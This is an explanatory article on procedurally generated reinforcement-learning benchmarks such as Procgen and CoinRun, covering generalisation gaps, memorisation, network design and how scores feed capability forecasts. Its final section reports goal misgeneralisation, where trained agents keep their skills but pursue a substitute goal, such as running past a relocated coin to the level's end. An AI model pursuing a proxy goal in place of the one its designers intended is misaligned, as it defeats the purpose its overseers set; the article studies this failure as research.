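# Procedurally generated benchmarks as evidence of generalisation in AI agents and their use in capability forecasts

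## Generated environments and the argument from score to forecast

A procedurally generated benchmark tests AI agents on items made by a program called a generator. Researchers usually write the generator for a simple game, and each run turns a random number into a new map, maze or puzzle. They train an agent on some of these items and test it on others it has never seen. Success on the unseen items is evidence that the agent has learned something general and has not just memorised answers, though the strength of this evidence is disputed. Forecasters can also use the scores, since a rise year after year might help them estimate when AI agents will cope with tasks that nobody prepared them for.

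### A program that draws mazes

A program might draw a maze, then put a mouse in one cell and a piece of cheese in another. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar game among the sixteen in Procgen, a suite of generated games from the AI company OpenAI. The maze program first picks a size, from 3 by 3 cells to 25 by 25. It starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall if no open path yet connects its two sides. This procedure, Kruskal's algorithm, leaves exactly one route between any two cells.

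The program computes all its "random" choices from a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same maze. Each seed therefore identifies one level, meaning one instance that the generator produces. A researcher can hold out levels for testing simply by making one list of seeds for training and another for testing.

The mouse is the agent, which chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on: the walls, the cheese, and the rules about what happens when a mouse walks into a wall. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the maze, and picks an action, which here is one of four directions. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, a number set by the game's designers. In this example, the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the start until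 the mouse finds the cheese or runs out of time, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to raise the return.

Suppose two mice are trained on the same 500 mazes. One stores a list of moves for each maze. The other keeps its left paw on the wall, which leads it to the cheese in any maze without loops, given enough time. Both get a return of 1 on every training level. On held-out levels, the first mouse has no list to follow, while the wall-follower still reaches the cheese. The first mouse has memorised competence, which means its success depends on having met the same or a nearly identical level in training. The wall-follower has abstracted competence, which means its success comes from a rule that also works on levels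 it has never met.

Different seeds can produce the same level. A grid of 3 by 3 cells allows only 192 mazes of this kind, which make 13,824 levels when every placement of mouse and cheese is counted. If the seed is a 32-bit number, with about 4.3 billion possible values, and all sizes are equally likely, then about 187 million seeds share those 13,824 levels. A researcher who holds out seeds for testing will therefore include a few repeats of training levels among the smallest mazes, but this is not a problem at 25 by 25.

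### The contextual Markov decision process

Researchers usually model a single task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a distribution $p$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For one maze, the states are the cells where the mouse can stand, and $T$ encodes the walls.

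Modelling a generator requires a whole family of such processes. Hallak and colleagues (2015) made this extension by adding a context, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to benchmarks. The context $c$ determines the level and can be a seed, an identity number or a list of parameters. It is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of an episode and stays the same until the episode ends. According to *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026), all contexts share the same states and actions, while the transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on $c$. Wall placement is one of Biedenkapp's examples of a context. "Up" is an available move in every maze, but from the same cell it leads to the next cell on one level and into a wall on another.

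A policy $\pi$ then has a score for the whole family $\mathcal{M}$, its expected return over the distribution of levels:

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_c$ is the single level that context $c$ picks out, and $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the policy's expected return on that level. The formula gives the policy's average return over many randomly drawn levels. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, so this average is the share of mazes it solves.

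To measure generalisation, researchers choose a set of training contexts $C_{train}$ and a set of testing contexts $C_{test}$, train on the one and report the expected return on the other. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the test levels. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap:

$$G(\pi) = \bar{R}_{\text{train}}(\pi) - \bar{R}_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

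The two terms on the right are the policy's expected returns over $C_{train}$ and over $C_{test}$. The gap is close to 1 for the mouse with the stored lists and 0 for the wall-follower. It is also about 0 for a mouse that wanders at random, because that mouse does equally badly everywhere. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

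This definition does not require the levels to have anything in common. Biedenkapp gives a toy case with two actions and a hidden context that is either 0 or 1, where the agent earns a reward only if its action differs from the context. If both contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot see which one it is in, every policy has an expected return of one half, so training cannot help. Mazes are easier because the walls are visible, so the agent can see most of what the seed has determined. A held-out score therefore depends on both the agent and the generator, which may or may not produce levels with a rule to find.

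### What the Atari games left open

For several years, the main testing ground for this kind of agent was the Arcade Learning Environment, which dates from 2013 and has no generator. It lets an agent play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In 2015 an algorithm called Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned from the screen image and reached human-level scores on a large fraction of the games. Researchers trained and tested their agents on the same games, from the same starting point.

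The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always has the same outcome, so a player with a good enough list of moves does not need to look at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence it has tried in a tree, replays the best one so far, and occasionally deviates at random to look for a better one. The Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix against DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders against 673. It lost to DQN in the other three games of that comparison. In an earlier experiment under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games.

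Their remedy was "sticky actions": at each step, there is a 25% chance that the environment repeats the agent's previous move instead of carrying out the new one. A stored list of moves soon stops matching the state of the game. The Brute's score fell to 308 points in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores hardly changed, at 3,123 and 687.

Sticky actions only catch an agent that plays without responding to the screen, so they expose the Brute but don't establish that DQN had learned to play. An agent could also memorise a game well enough to recover from a wrong step and still fail on a new level. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this with small mazes in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The maximum return was 2.1. In the simplest type of maze, agents trained on 10 levels and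 agents trained on 10,000 both reached 2.1 in training. On held-out levels, the agents trained on 10,000 still averaged 2.1, while those trained on 10 averaged −0.1. The researchers then tested both groups on their training levels with sticky actions, and the scores barely differed. A sticky action displaces the agent only slightly, and the networks tolerated small displacements without any special training. Starting the agent from a random cell did not reliably expose the memorisers either.

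So experimenters could use the noise to detect a replayed sequence of actions, but not to distinguish a skill from thorough memory of particular places. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues argue that this doubt applies to every Atari game, because agents keep meeting nearly identical situations however much noise the experimenter adds.

### The turn to generators

In supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples, the standard answer to this problem had long been to keep the test data separate from the training data. Zhang and colleagues urged the same for reinforcement learning, even when the environment is noisy. But a commercial video game has a limited number of levels to divide between training and testing. In 2018 OpenAI ran a contest in which agents trained on some levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and were tested on others. OpenAI later wrote in *Procgen Benchmark*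 (2019) that agents kept failing to generalise from so little data. The small number of levels also made progress hard to measure.

A generator removes the shortage of levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) presents generators for four games. The one for a dungeon game modelled on The Legend of Zelda draws a maze, removes some walls at random, puts the player on an empty tile, and places a key, an exit and some enemies far from the player. Across the four games, the number of possible levels ranges from about $10^8$ at low difficulty to $10^{24}$ at high difficulty.

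They also ran a comparison that was not possible with the Atari games. An agent trained on one hand-designed dungeon scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that dungeon, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on four other hand-designed ones, about the same as random play. On unseen generated dungeons at full difficulty, it scored 0.51 out of 6.87. An agent trained for the same number of steps, but on a new generated dungeon in every episode, scored 3.56, about half the maximum, and it cannot have done so by memorising dungeons.

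By the end of 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had added CoinRun, a platform game with a purpose-built level generator. Procgen followed in 2019. The method has since spread well beyond games. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that can produce about 100 billion small research projects. A short configuration file specifies each project, as a seed specifies a game level. In one project, an AI agent has to write a learning rule and a network design for game-playing agents. It can experiment on two environments, and its result is then scored on two others that it has not seen.

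### Four premises

Suppose that the best agent's score on held-out levels rises from year to year. Getting from that curve to a date by which AI agents will carry their skills over to new tasks takes an argument with four premises:

1. A high score on held-out levels shows abstraction.
2. Abstraction over one generator carries over to other tasks.
3. The score predicts performance on tasks that matter.
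4. A forecaster can extrapolate the trend in the score to a date.

The inference to abstraction explains an agent's score by supposing that it has learned a general rule, such as a rule for mazes when it solves mazes it has never seen. OpenAI relied on something like this inference when it presented Procgen as a "direct measure" of how quickly an agent learns generalisable skills.

Carry-over is a separate premise, that competence across one generator's levels brings some competence with mazes of another design or with a different game. It could fail for the mouse, whose mazes all came from one program, if its rule depends on something that program never varies, such as the absence of loops. The AI researcher François Chollet calls competence within the generator's levels local generalisation and competence beyond them broad generalisation. The premise can mean that the trained agent itself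 will do better elsewhere, or that the method that produced it will also produce good agents elsewhere, and the two are easily confused. The second reading is closer to OpenAI's stated expectation that many insights from Procgen would apply in more complex settings.

The premise about tasks that matter concerns predictive validity, which is how well a test score predicts performance on tasks outside the test. This is a statistical claim that could hold without the first two premises. For example, maze scores could track usefulness in an office merely because larger models happen to do better at both. Kirk and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning needs the premise. When the test tasks are close to those people will eventually use a system for, the test score is plainly the right measure, but benchmark tasks in this field are often very unlike the real ones.

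Extrapolation adds an assumption about the shape of the curve. Suppose the best agents solve 20%, 40% and 60% of held-out mazes in three successive years. A straight line reaches 100% two years later. An S-shaped logistic curve through almost the same three points reaches about 90% by then, and 99% nearly three years after that. The forecaster also has to decide which score counts as being able to do the task. On the logistic curve, choosing 99% instead of 90% makes the forecast date nearly three years later.

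## Held-out levels as a test of memorisation

The argument for basing forecasts on benchmark scores starts from the premise that an agent that scores highly on held-out levels has learned a rule. Most of the experiments supporting this premise date from 2018 to 2021. Researchers trained small neural networks from scratch on generated games and counted how many levels a network had to practise on before it could play new ones.

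### Reading the generalisation gap

The generalisation gap, the training score minus the held-out score, measures how much an agent gains from having practised on a level. Training lasts for millions of steps, so the agent plays each training level many times. The held-out levels come from the same generator, so they are no harder on average. If the agent scores lower on them, the difference must come from its practice on the training levels, apart from any chance difference in difficulty between the two sets.

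Suppose three agents have trained on the same 500 mazes, with these invented results:

| Agent | Training mazes solved | Held-out mazes solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 35% | 63 |
| B | 93% | 91% | 2 |
| C | 20% | 19% | 1 |

As a simple model of the results in the table, suppose an agent can solve a share $r$ of all mazes by skill or luck and has memorised a share $m$ of the remaining mazes in its training set. It then solves $r + (1-r)m$ of the training mazes but only $r$ of the held-out ones, so the gap is $(1-r)m$. For agent A, $r$ is 0.35 and $m$ works out to 0.97, so it has memorised nearly every training maze it could not otherwise solve. Agent B has few mazes left to memorise because it can already solve 91% of them without memorisation.

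Agent C has the smallest gap and is the worst of the three. If a mouse that moves at random also finds the cheese in 19% of mazes before time runs out, agent C has learned almost nothing. Readers therefore need the score of random play to interpret a gap. A gap of 1 or 2 points is also hard to distinguish from zero. With 100 mazes of each kind, the standard error of agent B's gap would be nearly 4 points, and with 10,000 of each it would still be about 0.4.

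Papers on Procgen rarely report the score for random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured it for eight of the games. The agents were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. After a short training run of 8 million steps, the gap between training and held-out scores in CoinRun was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 10. The held-out score was 5.72, against 3.28 for random play, so the agents had learned something. But they had very little skill despite the near-zero gap, since an agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained without any view of the screen scored about 5.

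Keshari's results in Heist, where the player has to find coloured keys to reach a gem, look more like agent A's. After 25 million steps the agents scored 6.94 on their 200 training levels, about twice what random play scored there. On held-out levels they scored 3.00, no better than random play, which scored 3.15. Each Heist level is scored either 0 or 10, so the agents finished about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the held-out ones.

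### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun in 2018 to be easy enough for existing algorithms to master, given enough training levels, so the game's difficulty cannot explain a failure on new levels. The player starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between is fatal. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the player dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. The generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the level's length and number of obstacles.

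They trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight had fixed training sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels plays each of them roughly 20,000 times. The researchers ran the experiment five times with fresh training sets, and did this for two neural networks. The smaller one has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and comes from the work on DQN. The larger one, called IMPALA after an earlier DeepMind system, has 15 layers. To get each score, they averaged over 10,000 episodes. The table gives some of the results that Cobbe and colleagues reported, as percentages of levels solved:

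| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 16,000, the IMPALA agents' training score hardly changed, but their held-out score rose from 67% to 98%. No one could have told from the training scores alone which agents would cope with a new level. At the bottom of the table, the gap between training and held-out scores disappears and both are high, so these agents must have learned something that works across CoinRun levels. They may not have learned to find the coin, since it was always at the right-hand end, and researchers later moved it to test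 what the agents were pursuing.

The number of training levels an agent needs to perform as well on new levels varies a lot between games. In a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 by 9 cells around it, IMPALA agents with added memory solved 92% of their training mazes and 68% of new ones after training on 1,000 levels. With 16,000 levels, enough to close the gap in CoinRun, they solved only 87% of new mazes. They needed about 128,000 levels to reach 99% on both.

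Cobbe and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap without adding levels. They trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels using several techniques from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, and covering patches of the image with random colours. All of these helped, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using the best one alone. Making the training more random, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by rewarding a less predictable policy, helped more.

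### Sixteen games and a fixed sequence of levels

Results from one game are weak evidence for a general claim about reinforcement learning. Procgen, released in 2019, extended the experiment to 16 games, including a shooter, several platform games, a maze and a version of Frogger. Every game gives the agent a 64-by-64-pixel image and 15 possible actions, so researchers can train the same network on any of them.

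Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps per game, on training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on the small sets almost always overfitted strongly, doing much better on those levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

Each of these training runs needs about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so repeating the full experiment for every new method would take too much computing time. The researchers therefore recommended training on a single set of 500 levels, followed by a zero-shot test on held-out levels. They chose 500 because the agents began to generalise at around that size, which left room for a better method to show an improvement. An easy version of the games uses 200 training levels and 25 million steps, and takes about three hours. The baseline agents overfitted heavily on 500 levels in most games. In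 some of the others, the gap between training and held-out scores was small only because the agents played badly on both sets of levels, as agent C does.

Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to imitate the way an Atari game presents its levels. They put the levels of each game in a fixed order and started every episode on the same first level. An agent that completed a level moved on to the next, and the episode ended when it failed. The sequence had no last level, but agents rarely got beyond the twentieth in any game. The researchers used the easy setting to make training manageable.

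In most games the agents became competent over the first several training levels, and their returns seemed to show steady progress. The researchers then tested the same agents on levels in random order and changed nothing else. Returns were far lower, which showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general. During training, an agent had to get through the early levels to see the later ones, so nearly all its practice had been on a handful of levels at the start of the sequence.

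A year earlier, Justesen and colleagues got a similar result with hand-designed levels of their Zelda-like dungeon game. Agents trained on four dungeons scored between 6.95 and 8.17 on those dungeons, close to the maximum, but only 1.91 out of 8 on a fifth. That is better than the 0.18 scored by random play, but much lower than the training scores would suggest.

### Why more levels can raise the training score

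In supervised learning, accuracy on the training data usually falls as the data set grows, because the model has more examples to fit. The small network's training score in the CoinRun table also falls at first, from 99.5% with 100 levels to 89.2% with 16,000, but then rises to 90.9% with unlimited levels. This rise is much larger in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in which the agent has to explore the level and collect several coins. Cobbe and colleagues found that training scores there fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, and then climbed to 15.2 with about 410,000. Held-out scores rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. Training scores also rose in many Procgen games once the training set had passed a certain size.

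Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum. A reinforcement learning agent improves by repeating what has earned it a reward, so it learns little from a level where it never earns one. If a training set has only a few levels and one is very hard, the agent can memorise the easy levels, but what it memorises doesn't help it on the hard one. With thousands of levels of every difficulty, memorising each one is difficult, and a skill learned on the easy levels may get the agent far enough into a harder one to earn some reward and learn from that level too. On this account, a training score that rises with the number of levels is itself a sign that the agent generalises from some training levels to others.

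For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues chose one hard level on which a random player is extremely unlikely to find any reward, and trained agents on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight games, although PPO makes good progress in these games when it trains on many levels.

Justesen and colleagues tested an explicit curriculum in their version of Frogger. Agents that trained only on levels of full difficulty scored 0 on unseen levels after 40 million steps. Other agents started on the easiest levels, and the generator raised the difficulty by one hundredth of the scale after every win and lowered it by the same amount after every loss. These agents won 57% of unseen levels at full difficulty. However, they won none of the five human-designed levels, so their skill was limited to what the generator produced.

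### Memory, network size and network design

Agents might do well on held-out levels simply because their networks are too small to memorise thousands of training levels. Zhang and colleagues tested how much a network could memorise by using mazes whose rewards followed no general rule. In the ordinary version, some kinds of object always carried a positive reward and others a negative one. In the altered version, each object in a training level had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed. The level's seed determined which rewards were reversed, so they stayed the same each time the agent returned to that level. To do well, an agent had to remember the rewards in each level separately.

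The agents with convolutional networks could memorise a surprising number of altered levels. They reached the maximum return of 2.1 on training sets of 10 and 100 levels and 2.0 on a set of 1,000, but only 1.2 on a set of 10,000. They scored below zero on held-out levels, as the design guaranteed. However, when the same kind of network trained on 1,000 ordinary mazes, it scored 2.0 on held-out ones. It learned something more general even though it had enough capacity to memorise all 1,000 mazes.

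Part of the reason is the design of the network. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in the image, so once it can recognise a good object in one corner, it can recognise it in the others. A fully connected network has to learn to recognise the object separately at each position. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on 1,000 ordinary mazes, and both reached a perfect score of 2.1 in training. On held-out mazes, the convolutional network scored 2.0 and the fully connected one 1.6.

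In Procgen, larger networks generalised better, even though their extra capacity could have let them memorise more of the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues compared the small network from the DQN work with three versions of IMPALA, the largest of which had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. After training on 500 levels, the larger networks did better on held-out levels. They also learned faster when they had unlimited levels, while the small network almost completely failed to train. The size of the benefit differed between games, but larger networks did better fairly consistently.

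Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Impoola* that a widened IMPALA network has 73% of its 1.44 million parameters in one layer, which has separate weights for every position in the image. Averaging each feature over all positions before this layer reduced the network to about 409,000 parameters. Across all 16 games, the largest network of the new design scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. The gain was greatest in games where the picture does not stay centred on the player and objects can appear anywhere. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues about fully connected networks. Weights tied to particular positions make it easier to fit the training levels and harder to apply what was learned to new ones.

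### When a visible game behaves like a partly hidden one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a way for the gap to arise other than memorisation. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters to feed them. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are. With practice, the robot learns to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours a policy that relies on the map alone. In a new zoo, the robot may misread a map drawn in an unfamiliar style. If this happens in more than 5% of new zoos, looking through the windows would have been the better policy.

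Nothing in this task is hidden, because the map is in plain view. But the robot has seen too few maps to be sure how to read a new one, so it is in much the same position as if the otters' location were partly concealed. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument. The training levels, $\mathcal{D}$, are compatible with many different accounts of how unseen levels work. Each account is a Markov decision process $\mathcal{M}$, and a Bayesian would give each one a probability in the light of $\mathcal{D}$. Now imagine a game in which somebody draws one of these processes at random, according to those probabilities, and the agent has to play it without knowing which one it is. A decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state is called a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues name this one the epistemic POMDP, $\mathcal{M}^{po}$,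 because the hidden part is what the agent does not know. They prove that a policy's expected return in this game is the same as its expected return at test time, provided the initial probabilities were right:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. The equation matters because the two kinds of process need different policies. In a fully observed process, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, and standard algorithms search for a policy of that kind. In a partially observed process, the best policy usually has to remember what has already failed, and the best policy without memory may have to choose at random. A policy that is optimal on the training levels can therefore do arbitrarily badly on new ones, even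 when they come from the same generator.

For example, an agent might play a game in which it has to name the piece of clothing in a picture. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 100 guesses. Suppose that, for a new picture, an ideal reasoner with the agent's training would give "shirt" a probability of 80% and "coat" 20%. A policy that always says "shirt" loses 100 points in 20% of cases, or 20 points on average. A policy that says "shirt" first and "coat" if that is wrong loses only 0.2 points on average. If the agent cannot remember its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. It then says "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points on average. On training pictures the agent already knows every answer, so it never needs a second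 guess and cannot learn to change its guess after a failure.

Ghosh and colleagues ran such a game with a standard set of clothing images. An agent trained with DQN repeated its wrong answers indefinitely. The researchers compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked down its list of likely labels. All three did equally well in training, but both variants did better on new images.

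A large gap can therefore arise either because an agent memorised levels or because it learned a real but imperfect rule and has no fallback when that rule fails. Agent A's 35% might mean that it reads about a third of new mazes correctly and keeps walking into the same wall in the others. In that case, its low held-out score would overstate how much it memorised.

Results from Procgen show signs of this. A PPO policy gives a probability for each action, and a tester can either draw actions according to these probabilities or always take the likeliest one. Keshari tried both on the same trained networks. In Miner, a game about digging for diamonds, drawing actions by probability gave a held-out score of 5.93, while always taking the likeliest action gave 0.60, below the 1.17 scored by random play. Keshari tentatively suggests that an agent committed to one action may repeat a failing path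 that a more random agent would eventually leave. This is what one would expect from Ghosh and colleagues' argument. But in FruitBot the likeliest action worked better in all six runs, so randomness does not always help. Ghosh and colleagues also show that general-purpose randomness can fail badly, because it takes no account of where the agent is unsure.

The researchers' own method, LEEP, is designed to add randomness where the training levels don't show which action is best. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of those levels, so that they tend to disagree in such cases. The final policy keeps every action that at least one of the four favours, and a penalty during training discourages unnecessary disagreement. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on held-out levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze training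 levels, PPO's held-out score fell as training went on and ended below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

### Procgen results from 2024 to 2026

Newer methods have raised held-out scores, but learning from a few hundred levels remains difficult. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO still shows significant differences between training and test performance in all 16 games. Trumpp and colleagues' improved network did better on unseen levels but did not remove the gap. In Keshari's 2026 experiments, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels averaged 0.33 on held-out levels of three games. On this scale, 0 is roughly the score of an agent that cannot see the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible score. Keshari had limited computing power and used a standard algorithm,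 so this is not the best result achieved so far.

Improvements also tend to work in some games and not in others. *Explore-Go* (2024) adds phases of pure exploration to training, lasting up to 200 steps in Procgen, so that the agent learns from a wider range of situations. On held-out levels, this made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games, seemed to help in three, and seemed to do slight harm in two. In all three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the situation can change a lot even if the agent hardly moves.

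In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent's held-out score can be predicted from its network alone. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each, tested every agent on 500 unseen levels, and then trained a second network to predict these scores from the agents' weights. Predictions from the raw weights had a correlation of 0.423 with the true scores. The correlation rose to 0.568 when the predictor instead received a few summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance, minimum and maximum of the weights. These better predictions still account for only about a third of the variation between agents. In a simpler maze environment, where each agent had trained on a single level, the correlations were 0.941 for raw weights and 0.885 for summary statistics.

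Moulin and colleagues then built the predictor into PPO, so that training also rewarded weights with a high predicted score. They trained 30 agents with the modified algorithm and 30 with ordinary PPO, and the first group scored higher on average on unseen levels throughout training.

The predictor may have learned to recognise agents that had made more progress of any kind, rather than specifically those that had relied less on memory. Its target was the held-out score, not the gap between training and held-out scores. Many of the 3,000 agents were also probably still near the beginning of learning, because each trained for only 150,000 steps, against the 25 million recommended for the easy version of Procgen. The predictor also had to learn from the results of real tests on held-out levels, so using it for another game would require running such tests again.

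## Constant features, reward design and wrongly learned goals

In every CoinRun level that Cobbe and colleagues used for training or testing, the coin lay at the far right. An agent that runs to the right and avoids obstacles will collect it every time, even if the coin has no influence on its behaviour. Another agent might look for the coin and go to it. Both do equally well on held-out levels, because the same generator makes those levels and puts the coin in the same place.

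The same problem arises with anything else a generator keeps constant. Let $R$ be the reward the designers wrote, and let $R'$ be a different one, such as a reward for touching the right-hand wall. If the same policies are optimal for both on every level the generator can produce, neither training nor held-out testing favours $R$ over $R'$. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two rewards tied in this way diverge sharply in some situation outside training, at least one capable agent that is optimal in training does very badly by $R$ in that situation. The proof does not show that training is likely to produce such an agent.

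A constant feature can lead to two kinds of failure. The agent's skill may fail, as with the wall-following mouse, which depends on mazes without loops and may circle a free-standing block of wall forever in a maze that has them. The agent may also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, a CoinRun agent that meets a coin halfway along a level might dodge every enemy and run straight past the coin.

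### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable point. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it. To measure how often, the researchers tested agents with an invisible coin. The agents missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so the coin had at least some influence on them. The researchers also trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly improved the result, and larger shares helped more.

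Every level also ends in a tall wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept going. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference. The policy and critic had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same constant layout.

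### Definition and preconditions

In Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a reward other than the intended one. The formal version compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory $\tau$, its sequence of states and actions:

$$P_{\text{goal}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R) \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} v(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

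The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the second over "devices" $d$, which are fixed policies without a goal. The weights $w$ and $v$ are prior probabilities. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average, $P_{\text{goal}} > P_{\text{device}}$, meaning that a goal explains the behaviour better than a device does.

In a test on a small grid, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. In larger games, choosing a prior over goals is hard, and the sums soon become impossible to compute.

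Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in the new setting. An agent that only memorises its training levels therefore cannot misgeneralise its goal, because it has no skill to carry over. High held-out scores, which count as evidence of abstraction, are also a sign that this failure has become possible. The researchers expect the agent to learn the substitute when it is simpler to detect than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback.

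### Mazes, keys and chests

Two of their other experiments used Procgen's maze game. In one, the researchers always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at a random point within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

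In the other maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem, favouring colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward never had to separate colour from shape, so neither choice is wrong by that reward. Choosing the gem is misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

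Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines vanish about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew the objects and simplified the maze, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green. The agents receive separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green one. An agent that happens to find its yellow target through the green image will later follow green things. Agents that differed only in their random training seed developed different preferences, although they were equally good at mazes. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow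 line while remaining highly capable.

Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the learned goal in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and then on another. They then offered the agents 276 different pairs of objects. Shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier finding. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A model with 57 fitted parameters predicted the choices from the agents' training history better than a version that used only the last stage. Brown and Young used one type of network and one random seed for each training history. They argue that the large number of histories makes up for this, but given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, repeating the study with new seeds seems worthwhile.

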